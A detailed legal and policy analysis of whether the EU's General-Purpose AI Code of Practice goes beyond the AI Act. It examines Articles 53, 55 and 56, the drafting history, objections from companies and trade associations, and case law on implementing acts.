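# Did the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Go Beyond the AI Act?

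## The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and the legal basis for a code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that sets out how AI companies can meet certain duties under the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of it deals with particular uses of AI systems, such as recruitment or policing, but Chapter V regulates the companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT. According to questions and answers on the code published by the European Commission, the EU's executive, these companies have had to comply since 2 August 2025 and have risked fines since 2 August 2026. They have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The AI Office, the part of the Commission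 that enforces Chapter V, appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting of the code.

Meta, some other companies and several trade associations objected that the code includes measures the Act does not require, while the Commission maintains that the code adds nothing to the law. The dispute concerns Articles 53 and 55, which contain eight main duties, and Article 56, which contains the mandate for a code.

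### Which companies have duties

Chapter V applies to the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers a model that "displays significant generality", can competently do many distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other companies' products. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

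A smaller group of providers has extra duties because their models carry "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale from the model to the products that others build on it. Harm to "society as a whole" is a very broad category, but the requirement that the risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities narrows the definition considerably. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer).

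### The eight duties

Article 53(1) of the AI Act places four duties on every provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Article 53*, part of an online edition of the Act, sets them out in just over two hundred words.

Point (a) requires the provider to document how it trained and tested the model, record the evaluation results, keep the documentation current, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Annex XI to the Act lists what the documentation must contain "at a minimum". Point (b) requires the provider to inform downstream companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems. They must receive enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum information, and the provider may still protect its trade secrets and intellectual property.

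Point (c) requires the provider to "put in place a policy to comply with Union law on copyright and related ...". In particular, the policy must identify and respect reservations made by rightsholders under Article 4(3) of the 2019 Copyright Directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". The Directive permits text and data mining (the automated analysis of large bodies of text, images or other data) of works that the miner can lawfully access, unless the rightsholder has reserved the work from such use. Point (d) requires a public summary of the content used for training, which must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow a template from the AI Office.

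Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters and architecture public, are exempt from points (a) and (b), but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

Article 55(1) then adds four duties for the systemic-risk group. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, a law firm's copy of the provision, shows how short they are: about 120 words for the whole of the EU's safety regime for the most capable models. The provider must:

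- (a) evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and a written record of it;
- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, and their sources, whether they stem from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
- (c) track and document serious incidents and possible remedies, and report the relevant information to the AI Office "without undue delay";
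- (d) ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

This list is not detailed enough to build a compliance programme on. The article does not specify who should carry out evaluations or how often, how many days a company has to report an incident, or what security standard it must meet. Point (b) sets no threshold at which a risk counts as sufficiently mitigated. The vagueness is easy to defend, because a specific test protocol written into the law in 2024 would be obsolete by now. But it also means that almost any concrete instruction will contain something that is not in the article.

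The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, supply some of the missing detail. Recital 114 calls for the necessary evaluations "in particular prior to" the model's first release and mentions testing by the company itself or by independent outsiders, "as appropriate". Its examples of how a provider might manage risk include accountability and governance processes, and monitoring after release. Recital 115 covers the theft and accidental leakage of models, and suggests protecting a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) with physical and digital access controls. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but impose no duties. Much of the later argument about the code concerns measures that have clear support in a recital but only general support in an article.

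A code of practice cannot change the documentation lists in Annexes XI and XII, but Article 53(6) of the Act empowers the Commission to do so by delegated act, a binding measure that Parliament or the Council can block.

### Article 56, paragraph by paragraph

Under the Act, codes of practice make the first attempt to work out what "adequate" and "sufficiently detailed" mean in practice. The text below is Article 56 as the legislature adopted it in 2024, reproduced from Mishcon de Reya's *Article 56 Codes of Practice*.

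Under paragraph 1, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate codes at EU level in order to "contribute to the proper application of this Regulation", taking international approaches into account. Applying a regulation means putting its existing rules into effect, so a measure that helps a company carry out one of the eight duties fits this purpose easily. A measure that serves the Act's broad aims, such as safety or respect for fundamental rights, but is not tied to a specific duty fits only if "proper application" also covers those aims.

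Under Article 56(2), the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, must aim to ensure that codes "cover at least the obligations provided for in Articles 53 and 55". Much of the dispute is about this wording. "At least" sets a minimum, so a code that left out incident reporting, for example, would fall short. Taken alone, the phrase leaves room for a code to go further. But Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let providers use a code to demonstrate compliance only with the duties in those articles, so a measure that corresponds to none of those duties can't be used for that purpose.

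The same paragraph lists four issues that a code should include:

- (a) how providers keep the documentation for authorities and downstream companies up to date as markets and technology change;
- (b) the right level of detail for the training-content summary;
- (c) the type and nature of the systemic risks at EU level, with their sources where appropriate;
- (d) the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing those risks, including how to document them.

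The list omits copyright policy, incident reporting and cybersecurity, but they still fall within the code's scope because the word "including" precedes the list and the provision refers generally to Articles 53 and 55. The last two items matter most for the charge of overreach. Item (c) expressly authorises the code to name risks, which Article 55 leaves unnamed, and recital 116 describes the result as a "risk taxonomy". Item (d) expressly authorises it to set out procedures, but these must be proportionate to the risks, take account of their severity and probability, and reflect the different ways in which risks can arise between a model's developer and its eventual users. A critic can therefore accept that the code may contain procedures and still argue that a particular measure is disproportionate.

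Under Article 56(3) of the AI Act, the AI Office may invite providers and national authorities to participate in drawing up a code, while civil society, industry, academia and independent experts "may support the process". The provision does not specify who writes the draft. The AI Office gave that task to the independent experts, although the provision mentions them only in a supporting role.

Under paragraph 4, codes should set out clear objectives and contain "commitments or measures, including key performance indicators as appropriate", to make sure that signatories achieve them. In the finished code, a commitment is a general promise and a measure is a specific step under it. A key performance indicator is a quantity that shows whether the step is working. The legislature therefore expected a code to be more concrete than the Act's articles and to include measurable indicators where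 appropriate. Codes should also take account of the interests of everyone concerned, "including affected persons", and not only those of the companies that sign.

Under Article 56(5), the AI Office must aim to ensure that participants report to it regularly on what they have done under the code and the results, in a way that reflects their size and capacity. The eight duties do not include regular reporting. Article 53 requires documents on request, and Article 55 requires reports about serious incidents. Article 56 itself therefore allows for the possibility that joining a code brings at least one task that a provider outside it would not have in that form.

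Under **paragraph 6**, the AI Office and the Board monitor whether the code achieves its objectives, assess whether it covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publish their finding on its adequacy. The 2024 version also let the Commission give a code "general validity" across the Union by approving it through an implementing act, a binding measure that passes through a committee of member states. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced the paragraph in July 2026 and removed that power.

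Paragraph 7 lets the AI Office invite all providers of general-purpose models to sign the code. Providers without a systemic-risk model may sign only the part on Article 53. Paragraph 8 provides for reviewing and adapting the code, especially as technical standards emerge.

Paragraph 9 set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code. If no code was final by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could lay down "common rules" for implementing Articles 53 and 55 by implementing act. Those rules would have bound every provider, so companies had a reason to take part in the drafting even if they disliked the result. An implementing act can set uniform conditions for applying a law but cannot amend or supplement it, so the common rules could have spelled out the eight duties in detail but could not have added new ones.

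### Three routes to compliance

Articles 53(4) and 55(2), which are worded almost identically, give providers more than one way to show that they meet their duties. The first is to rely on a code of practice, but only "until a harmonised standard is published", so the Act makes the code a stopgap.

The second route is the harmonised standard, a technical specification that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A provider that follows it enjoys a presumption of conformity with the duties it covers, which an authority must rebut if it disagrees. Following a code is only evidence of compliance, and the Commission may still find that evidence insufficient. No harmonised standard for these duties existed when they began to apply in August 2025, so providers had to choose between the code and the remaining route.

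That third route is to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Recital 117 expressly includes providers who "choose not to rely on" a code. The Act therefore obliges nobody to sign, and a company can comply in full without adopting any of the code's measures. How free that choice is depends on what the Commission accepts as adequate. In its guidance on signing, the Commission suggests that a non-signatory explain its approach through a gap analysis, which compares its own measures with those in the code, so the code serves as a point of reference even for a company that has rejected it.

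These provisions refer to an "approved" code, which caused some confusion because the 2024 version of Article 56(6) included two steps that could count as approval, the adequacy finding and the implementing act. Under the Commission's guidance, the adequacy finding is enough, so providers can rely on the code once the AI Office and the Board have found it adequate.

### How codes entered the Act

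Codes of practice were a late addition to the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not cover general-purpose models, and the two halves of the EU legislature each drafted rules for them without using codes of practice. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, wrote an Article 4b on general-purpose AI systems and left the Commission to adjust the requirements by implementing act. Parliament wrote an Article 28b that put requirements for "foundation models", the usual term at the time, directly in the law.

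In November 2023, during the trilogue, the closed negotiation in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle a final text, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against "un-tested norms" for foundation models. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead, according to the Reuters report in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would publish model cards, short descriptions of a model's capabilities and limits. They would face sanctions only after systematic breaches and an impact assessment, as Euractiv (2023) reported from the same paper. An unnamed Parliament official told Euractiv, "This is a declaration of war."

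Within days, a compromise that included codes of practice had been proposed. The institutions published no minutes, so the link between the joint paper and the codes is inferred from their timing and similar vocabulary, though the inference is fairly safe. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a presidency note of 28 November 2023, contains an early version of Article 56 that differs from the adopted text.

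| Point | Negotiating text, November 2023 | Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of codes | "an element to enforce the proper application" of the Act | "contribute to the proper application" of the Act |
| Content | "shall cover, but not necessarily be limited to" the duties | should "cover at least" the duties |
| Effect of following an approved code | Presumption of conformity | A means to demonstrate compliance |
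| Role of systemic-risk providers in drafting | A duty to engage with the Commission | An invitation from the AI Office |
| If no adequate code exists | No fallback in the article | Common rules by implementing act |

The second row bears directly on the overreach question. The November wording openly allowed a code to contain more than the duties. Its replacement may be a deliberate narrowing or just a tidier way of saying the same thing, and it is impossible to tell which without minutes. The third row is easier to interpret: the negotiators weakened the legal benefit of following a code and kept the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards. They also changed the duties themselves. The November text covered systemic risks from placing a model on the market, putting it into service or using it, and the final Article 55 also covers risks from its development. The computing threshold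 for the systemic-risk group fell from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, which brought smaller models into the group.

The three governments' joint paper had proposed codes as a substitute for binding duties, but the Act made them a way of meeting those duties. When negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed and that systemic-risk models would face strict rules on evaluation, risk mitigation and incident reporting. The Act included codes largely because of governments that wanted less regulation, though companies would later attack the code itself as excessive regulation.

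### The drafting and the three chapters

The experts published a first draft on 14 November 2024 and a second on 19 December 2024 (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024). The third draft followed on 11 March 2025 (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, progress page, March 2025). The final text came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the statutory deadline and just over three weeks before the duties began to apply. The Commission counted more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

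The final code has three separately authored chapters, available as separate downloads from the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Transparency and Copyright chapters address all providers of general-purpose models. The Transparency chapter contains a standard form for the documentation required by Article 53(1)(a) and (b), and the Copyright chapter covers the copyright policy required by Article 53(1)(c). The Safety and Security chapter covers the duties in Article 55, which apply only to the small group of providers that have models with systemic risk.

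The code has no chapter on the training-content summary, although Article 56(2) lists the summary's level of detail among the issues for a code to cover. The AI Office wrote a template for the summary in a parallel process and took comments from the code's participants. Article 53(1)(d) requires providers to follow that template, so the template binds them whether or not they signed the code.

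## Who said the code went too far, and what they claimed

Technology companies and their trade associations accused the drafters of overreach after the second draft, the third draft and the final text. The drafters revised the code between versions, so an objection to the second draft may not apply to the code that companies signed or refused to sign. Critics also meant different things by overreach, and some prominent complaints were about cost or timing instead.

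### Objections to the second draft

CCIA Europe, the European branch of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group for technology companies, published *EU's GPAI Code* (2024) on 19 December 2024, the same day the second draft came out. It claimed that the draft revived ideas that EU legislators had "explicitly rejected" while negotiating the AI Act, such as mandatory third-party assessment and different treatment for smaller and larger developers. It also said the copyright measures went far beyond the Act's scope.

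CCIA Europe cited no negotiating document for either rejection. The example about developer size looks doubtful, since Article 56(5) requires the AI Office to take account of participants' size and capacity, at least when they report on their progress under a code. CCIA Europe also objected to the procedure. Participants had only ten days to comment on the first draft, and CCIA Europe doubted that the drafters could have dealt with hundreds of responses in the two weeks that followed. That complaint may well be fair, but a rushed process doesn't show that the code went beyond the Act.

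In January 2025, eight digital lobby groups told the Commission that the code would add requirements "not provided for in the scope" of the Act (Stieffatre, 2025, *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"*). On 4 February, Joel Kaplan, Meta's new head of global policy, told an audience in Brussels that the code introduced "even more rules that go beyond the AI Act" and that they were unworkable (Kroet, 2025, *Meta top official warns penalising US companies will not make EU competitive*). He also complained of unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source models, but he doesn't name a particular measure in either report.

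Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* later cited Meta's early refusal as an indication that decisions to sign had little to do with the code's substance. But Kaplan had said only that Meta would not sign the draft "as it stands today". He made almost the same accusation in July, after two more rounds of drafting, which gives the article's view some support.

Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, also criticized the code at this point, calling it a step in the wrong direction, according to Nover in *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*.

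The companies argued their case in much more detail in private papers to the German government, which are now public in the Bundestag's lobby register. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent two papers to the economy ministry on 10 February 2025. In the shorter one, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft argued that the transparency and copyright commitments went beyond the Act's scope. It objected that the drafters had treated the Act's recitals as enforceable obligations. It wanted them to delete Measures 2.3 and 2.4, which in its view made providers prove copyright compliance in advance. It also said that several safety commitments extended beyond models, which Chapter V covers, to the AI systems other companies build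 with them.

*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a two-page unsigned paper in the same register, is blunter. Under the heading "Scope Creep", it says the draft included measures that "lack a legal basis and contradict legislative agreements". Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025) identifies the registrant as Google Germany GmbH, which sent the paper to the finance ministry on 17 February 2025. Google may not have written the paper alone.

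The section on scope creep deals only with copyright policy and mandatory third-party risk assessment, and cites no article of the Act. Separate sections, "Excessive Demands" and "Economic Risk", cover trade secrets, reporting every six months and the cost to European industry.

Google also sent the digital ministry the most thorough version of the argument, on 25 February 2025. *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* is a seven-page joint paper by providers of general-purpose models, headed "confidential", and does not name the companies that endorsed it. Several of its sentences are almost identical to sentences in Microsoft's paper, so Microsoft probably contributed to it or worked from the same source. It is not known whether Meta endorsed the paper.

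The providers went through the draft by number. Among other things, they claimed that these items exceeded the Act:

- due diligence on the copyright status of datasets obtained from others (Measure 2.3);
- licence terms that would make downstream companies evaluate their own AI systems, with the model provider responsible for enforcement (Measure 10.5);
- compulsory sharing of risk-assessment tools and best practices (Measure 10.8);
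- repeated reporting on external evaluations over a model's lifetime (Measure 16.2);
- energy reporting that covered who owned the hardware, where it stood and what emissions it caused.

They described other measures only as burdensome. For example, they wanted companies to repeat evaluations after a material change in the model rather than automatically every six months, but they did not claim that the Act ruled out a six-month cycle. They also asked the drafters to distinguish measures that count towards legal compliance from optional extras. This was a sensible request, because labelling the optional measures would have left much less to dispute.

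### Objections to the third draft

After the third draft appeared in March 2025, Microsoft welcomed "stronger alignment" between the transparency section and the Act in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which it sent to the economy ministry on 8 April. Its remaining claims of overreach were narrower and easier to check. Microsoft said the Act concerns computing power used to develop a model, so the code should not ask for the amount used to run it. It also said the Act requires reports of serious incidents, so the code should not require reports of "near-misses". Finally, it argued that external assessment should be optional because recital 114 allows either internal or external testing.

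Other objections in that paper were about good practice. Microsoft disliked the detailed credentials, such as a PhD, that the draft proposed for evaluation team members, mainly because nobody had shown that such credentials improved evaluations.

Trade associations kept the broader accusation going. Elias Papadopoulos of DOT Europe, which represents internet companies, said that third-party risk assessment remained mandatory in the draft "although not an obligation in the AI Act itself", according to Kroet, in *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*. CCIA published its own list on its blog. Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code* alleged "entirely new measures that have no legal basis in the AI Act". The list included:

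- new definitions of open source;
- opt-out protocols that rightsholders could impose without involving AI developers, and an EU process for standardising such protocols;
- requirements for models still in development, many of which would never reach the market;
- mandatory external assessment, which CCIA again said legislators had rejected;
- detailed rules on how to set up evaluation teams;
- evaluations that account for how others might build the model into their systems.

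CCIA also argued that if the code demanded more than the Act, companies that signed would be worse off than those that did not, which would defeat the purpose of a voluntary compliance tool.

Much of the criticism that spring was about cost, complexity and legal uncertainty rather than overreach. BDI's *Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from the main federation of German industry, objected to costly reporting and compliance, especially for industrial users of AI. Allied for Startups' *Industry Joint Statement on the Code of Practice on General-Purpose AI*, which twelve other organisations supported, called the draft a step in the right direction but too complex and burdensome. EuroISPA (2025), an association of internet service providers, published a joint statement whose signatories included CCIA Europe, DOT Europe and the Business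 Software Alliance. The statement warned of legal uncertainty and asked for enough time to comply. These criticisms add little to the case for overreach, because a measure can be expensive or unclear and still have a firm basis in the Act.

Some critics thought the drafters had not gone far enough. Iacob Gammeltoft of News Media Europe, which represents 2,700 news brands, told Kroet that copyright law requires companies to obtain lawful access to works, and that a promise of "best efforts" falls short. Fifteen rightsholder organisations had already warned the Commission in January that the draft at that time contradicted copyright law. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy & Technology Europe, a digital rights group, objected that the third draft left the assessment of serious risks to fundamental rights optional. A code can go beyond the Act on one subject and fall short on another,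 so criticism from both directions does not prove that the drafters got the balance right.

### Objections to the final text

CCIA Europe responded in *AI Act* (2025) on 10 July 2025, the day the final code came out. It conceded that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures but said the copyright section had "worsened". It said three copyright measures fell outside the Act's remit: complaint handling, specific requirements for search engines, and vague processes for developing new opt-out methods. It repeated that signatories would be at a disadvantage to non-signatories.

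By July, CCIA Europe had softened its position on external evaluators. In December and in the spring, it had claimed that legislators rejected mandatory external assessment. In July it called the measures on external evaluation "overly prescriptive and disproportionate" and did not repeat the earlier claim. It still thought that "key measures" exceeded the Act's agreed scope, but all the examples it gave of such measures came from the copyright chapter.

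Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, found the final text simpler and closer to the Act's wording than the early drafts, but complained about bureaucracy and vague testing duties.

Meta announced on 18 July that it would not sign the code. In a LinkedIn post reported by Kroet in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, Kaplan wrote that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". In the post, he named no article of the Act and no measure in the code. According to TipRanks' *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says*, he cited in support a letter in which 44 large European companies, including Airbus, Bosch and Siemens, had asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock". The letter's main request is weak evidence for his charge, because a company could reasonably want more time even if every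 measure in the code came straight from the Act.

Google signed twelve days later. In Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Walker said the final version was an improvement but warned that "departures from EU copyright law" and requirements that expose trade secrets could slow the development of AI in Europe. He did not repeat the claim, made in a paper Google had circulated in February, that measures lacked a legal basis in the Act. Google still accepted every measure, as MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) noted.

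xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It called the copyright provisions "clearly" an overreach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and said that other requirements were very harmful to innovation. The statement criticised the Act and the code in the same sentence, so it is unclear whether xAI thought the code exceeded the Act or that both asked too much.

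OpenAI made no such complaint when it announced that it would sign, and described the code as a workable way to meet the EU's rules, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. The French developer Mistral signed the code, although it had joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the Act, which the Commission refused.

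Microsoft also signed the code. By June it had turned to the Commission's separate guidelines on which models and companies the rules cover. In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, it asked for a grace period for signatories and a tenfold increase in the computing threshold for systemic risk. That threshold is in the Act, so on this point Microsoft was objecting to the law rather than the code.

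### The accusation in 2026

Meta was still asking for changes a year after its refusal. Lobbyregister's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2026), in the version of 29 June 2026, records Meta's request that the Commission revise and harmonise the code, the guidelines and the transparency templates. Meta first registered that request in September 2025.

Lobbyregister's *Facebook Germany GmbH* (2026), updated on 31 August, describes a wider campaign by the same subsidiary to pause implementation of the Act and make it more consistent with the Copyright Directive and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Meta sent the digital ministry papers on this in February and March 2026. These short descriptions are more about timing and conflicts between laws than about Kaplan's July 2025 charge that measures lacked a basis in the Act.

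Google signed the general-purpose AI code, but in 2026 it made the same kind of charge against another code, on labelling AI-generated content under Article 50 of the AI Act. Google argued that many provisions in the second draft of that code lacked a clear legal basis, and it compared the draft's wording with the Act's. For example, Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI output "in a machine-readable format", while the draft required at least two layers of marking. Readers can check this argument, though Google may be wrong about what follows from the difference.

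### Four claims that need different evidence

These statements contain four separate claims, and a company can be right about one and wrong about the others.

| Claim | Who made it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The measure has no basis in the Act | CCIA Europe, DOT Europe, Meta, Microsoft, and the papers Google filed | Reporting near-misses (Microsoft, third draft) |
| Legislators considered the measure and rejected it | CCIA Europe and the papers Google filed | Mandatory external assessment (CCIA Europe, second and third drafts) |
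| The measure conflicts with other EU law | Google on signing, and the providers' joint paper | Proving copyright compliance in advance, which the joint paper said reverses the burden of proof (second draft) |
| Signatories have heavier duties than non-signatories | CCIA Europe | The third draft and the final text as a whole |

To prove that a measure in the code has no basis in the Act, a critic has to compare it with the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and the annexes, and show that it isn't a way of carrying out any of them. The critic also has to deal with Article 56, which authorises the code to set out procedures for managing systemic risk. The hard part is deciding whether a detailed instruction specifies an existing duty or adds a new one.

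The AI Act's recitals make it harder to compare the code with the Act. Microsoft told the drafters in February 2025 not to turn recitals into obligations, and in April it relied on recital 114 to argue that external testing is optional. These positions are compatible, but the code's defenders can also use recitals to interpret the Act.

CCIA Europe named specific measures, so each of its claims can be compared with the Act. It could be wrong about complaint handling and still be right about search engines. Kaplan's statement named no measures, so it cannot be checked this way. Even if every measure on CCIA Europe's list had a basis in the Act, Meta could say that it had others in mind. If one measure had no basis, that would support a weaker claim than Kaplan's, which was that measures in the code go "far beyond" the Act. The fairest way to test Meta's accusation is therefore to use the specific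 objections of CCIA Europe, Microsoft and the joint paper, checking first whether each measure they attacked survived into the final text.

To support the claim that lawmakers considered and rejected a requirement, a critic must at least produce a proposal or negotiating text that contained it and show that the adopted Act left it out. Even then, the reason for the omission may be unclear without minutes of the negotiations.

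To show that the code includes a requirement legislators rejected, critics must also show that the two requirements match. In their joint paper, the providers objected to Measure 10.5 on the ground that legislators had rejected "liabilities for downstream activities". A duty to enforce licence terms is related to liability for what customers do, but is not the same. Legislators can also refuse to impose a requirement on every provider without forbidding a voluntary code to include it. Proof of rejection would be useful evidence about what Articles 53 and 55 mean, but it would not settle the question.

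To show that the code conflicts with other EU law, a critic has to cite a specific provision, such as one in copyright or trade-secret law, and show that a provider cannot comply with both that provision and the code, or that the code misstates the law. A measure that is merely stricter than copyright law doesn't conflict with it, because a company is free to promise more than the law requires.

Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, so a measure stricter than copyright law may still go beyond what the Act requires. Google's phrase "departures from EU copyright law" could mean either contradictions of that law or stricter measures, and Google did not say which departures it meant. The rightsholders also alleged a conflict with copyright law, but they complained that the drafters asked too little of AI companies.

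In the spring of 2025, CCIA first claimed that the code would place heavier duties on signatories than on companies that choose "alternative adequate means". The text of the code cannot prove this, because it depends on what the Commission accepts from those other companies. The duties did not yet apply at the time, so there was no practice to compare. Now that the AI Office can impose fines, the claim can be tested against how it treats signatories and non-signatories.

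CCIA said overreach put signatories at a disadvantage, but they could be at a disadvantage even if every measure in the code served a duty in the Act. If the Act allows several ways to meet a duty and the code prescribes a demanding one, a signatory will have more work than a company that persuades the AI Office to accept something simpler. If the AI Office instead judged every company against the code, signing would add no burden, but any measure with no basis in the Act would also affect companies that had not signed.

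## How to tell specifying a duty from adding one

Most of the companies that alleged overreach did not explain which legal rule a code would break by asking for more than the Act. Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, made the strongest legal case for the claim. In *When Guidance Becomes Overreach*, published on the legal website Verfassungsblog on 8 April 2025, he argued that the Commission would exceed its constitutional powers if it approved the third draft unchanged. Parts of his argument have since failed, but the rest leads to a usable test for individual measures.

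### Ebers's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. The code will count as "part of EU law", because it will work much like a harmonised standard. Its authors must therefore respect the rule of law, both in their procedure and in what they write.
2. The code takes effect only when the Commission approves it through an implementing act under Article 56(6).
3. Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) governs implementing acts, and such an act may neither amend nor supplement the law it implements.
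4. The third draft contains requirements that the AI Act does not.
5. By approving that draft, the Commission would therefore exceed its implementing powers and undermine a compromise between Parliament and the Council.

Ebers contrasts Article 291 with Article 290, which lets the legislature empower the Commission to supplement a law or amend its non-essential parts. Under the AI Act, the Commission can amend the annexes that list the required documentation through delegated acts, but it can approve codes only through implementing acts. This supports Ebers, because the legislature chose delegated acts where it wanted the Commission to be able to change the requirements.

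Ebers argued that the draft added requirements, citing its provisions on outside evaluators and copyright. He left open whether those provisions were reasonable. He objected that a code exists to clarify duties, and that the drafters risked turning it into a "Trojan horse" for rewriting the Act.

Ebers also criticised the procedure. An EU regulation governs how standards bodies work, while the drafters of the code had only the sparse wording of Article 56 to guide them. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part on a very short timetable, and many of the academics in charge had no background in law or technical standards. Ebers is right that the procedure had few rules, but such a procedure can still produce a text that stays within the Act.

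### Is the code part of EU law?

The idea that a technical document can be part of EU law comes from a dispute about gravel. James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, bought the gravel from Irish Asphalt under a contract that required it to meet a national standard, which reproduced a European one. Because a private standards body had written the European standard, the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, could interpret it at all.

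In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court held that a standard for construction products was part of EU law. Products that complied with the standard were presumed to meet the basic legal requirements, and the Court reached its conclusion because that presumption depended on the standard's wording. Manufacturers could prove compliance in other ways, but the Court did not think this removed the standard's legal effects. It also stressed that the Commission had controlled the work by requesting the standard, monitoring its drafting and publishing the reference that gave it legal effect.

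Lawyers disagreed about how far the ruling went. *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* argued that the phrase "part of Union law" concerned only the Court's power to answer questions from national courts. In *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction*, van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin (2017) instead read the phrase as a sign that the Court would examine more actively whether standards were lawful.

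A later case supports the broader reading. Public.Resource.Org, a US non-profit, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for copies of toy safety standards. The Commission refused, and the Court ruled against it on 5 March 2024 (C-588/21 P). According to IPPT's *Toy safety standards part of EU law* (2024), the standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, so the rule of law creates an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The judgment supports the link that Ebers's argument needs between a text's legal status and the rule of law, although it concerned access to standards, not their content.

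Ebers's argument faces a difficulty because the code lacks the presumption of conformity on which the Court relied in *James Elliott*. The Act reserves that presumption for harmonised standards. Ebers mistakenly assumed that compliance with an approved code would also create it, and another analysis from early 2025, *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, made the same assumption.

*James Elliott* contains a second line of reasoning that fits the code better. The Court recalled that it can interpret texts by outside bodies, even non-binding ones, if they are "by their nature measures implementing or applying an act of EU law". Article 56 provides for codes to contribute to the proper application of the Act, and companies may rely on a code once the Commission has found it adequate. The Court would therefore probably agree to interpret the code if a national court asked it to.

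That would help critics less than it might seem, because a text can be part of EU law without creating obligations for everyone it describes. In the gravel case, the Court also held that the standard did not bind the Irish court on how or when to test the aggregate for the purposes of the contract.

### When does detail become an addition?

Ebers is right that implementing acts may not supplement a law, but the Court has interpreted that prohibition narrowly. The leading case is *Parliament v Commission* (2014), C-65/13, about EURES, a network of European employment services. An EU regulation required national employment services to cooperate in matching workers with vacancies. The Commission adopted an implementing decision that re-established EURES to organise this work, and Parliament asked the Court to annul it.

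The Court began from the premise that the Commission's task is to provide "further detail" so that a law works in the same way in every member state. Its provisions qualify as detail if they comply with the law's essential general aims and are "necessary or appropriate" for implementing it, without supplementing or amending it. Parliament attacked six provisions and lost on every one. Three of the rulings are particularly relevant to the code:

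- The decision promoted measures to help young workers move abroad, although the regulation gave no priority to the young. The Court accepted this as further detail about the cooperation that the regulation required.
- The decision opened the network to private employment agencies. Parliament objected that the regulation covered only public bodies, but the Court found no provision that reserved the cooperation to them.
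- The decision included "complementary services" that, by its own description, were not obligatory under the regulation. The Court allowed them because national services already tended to offer more than the legal minimum.

So a critic can't prove overreach just by showing that a requirement isn't in the text of the law. Ebers quotes the prohibition on supplementing but does not discuss how much detail the Court allowed. Parliament often objected to EURES on the same ground as he objects to the draft code, that the legislation does not provide for the requirement.

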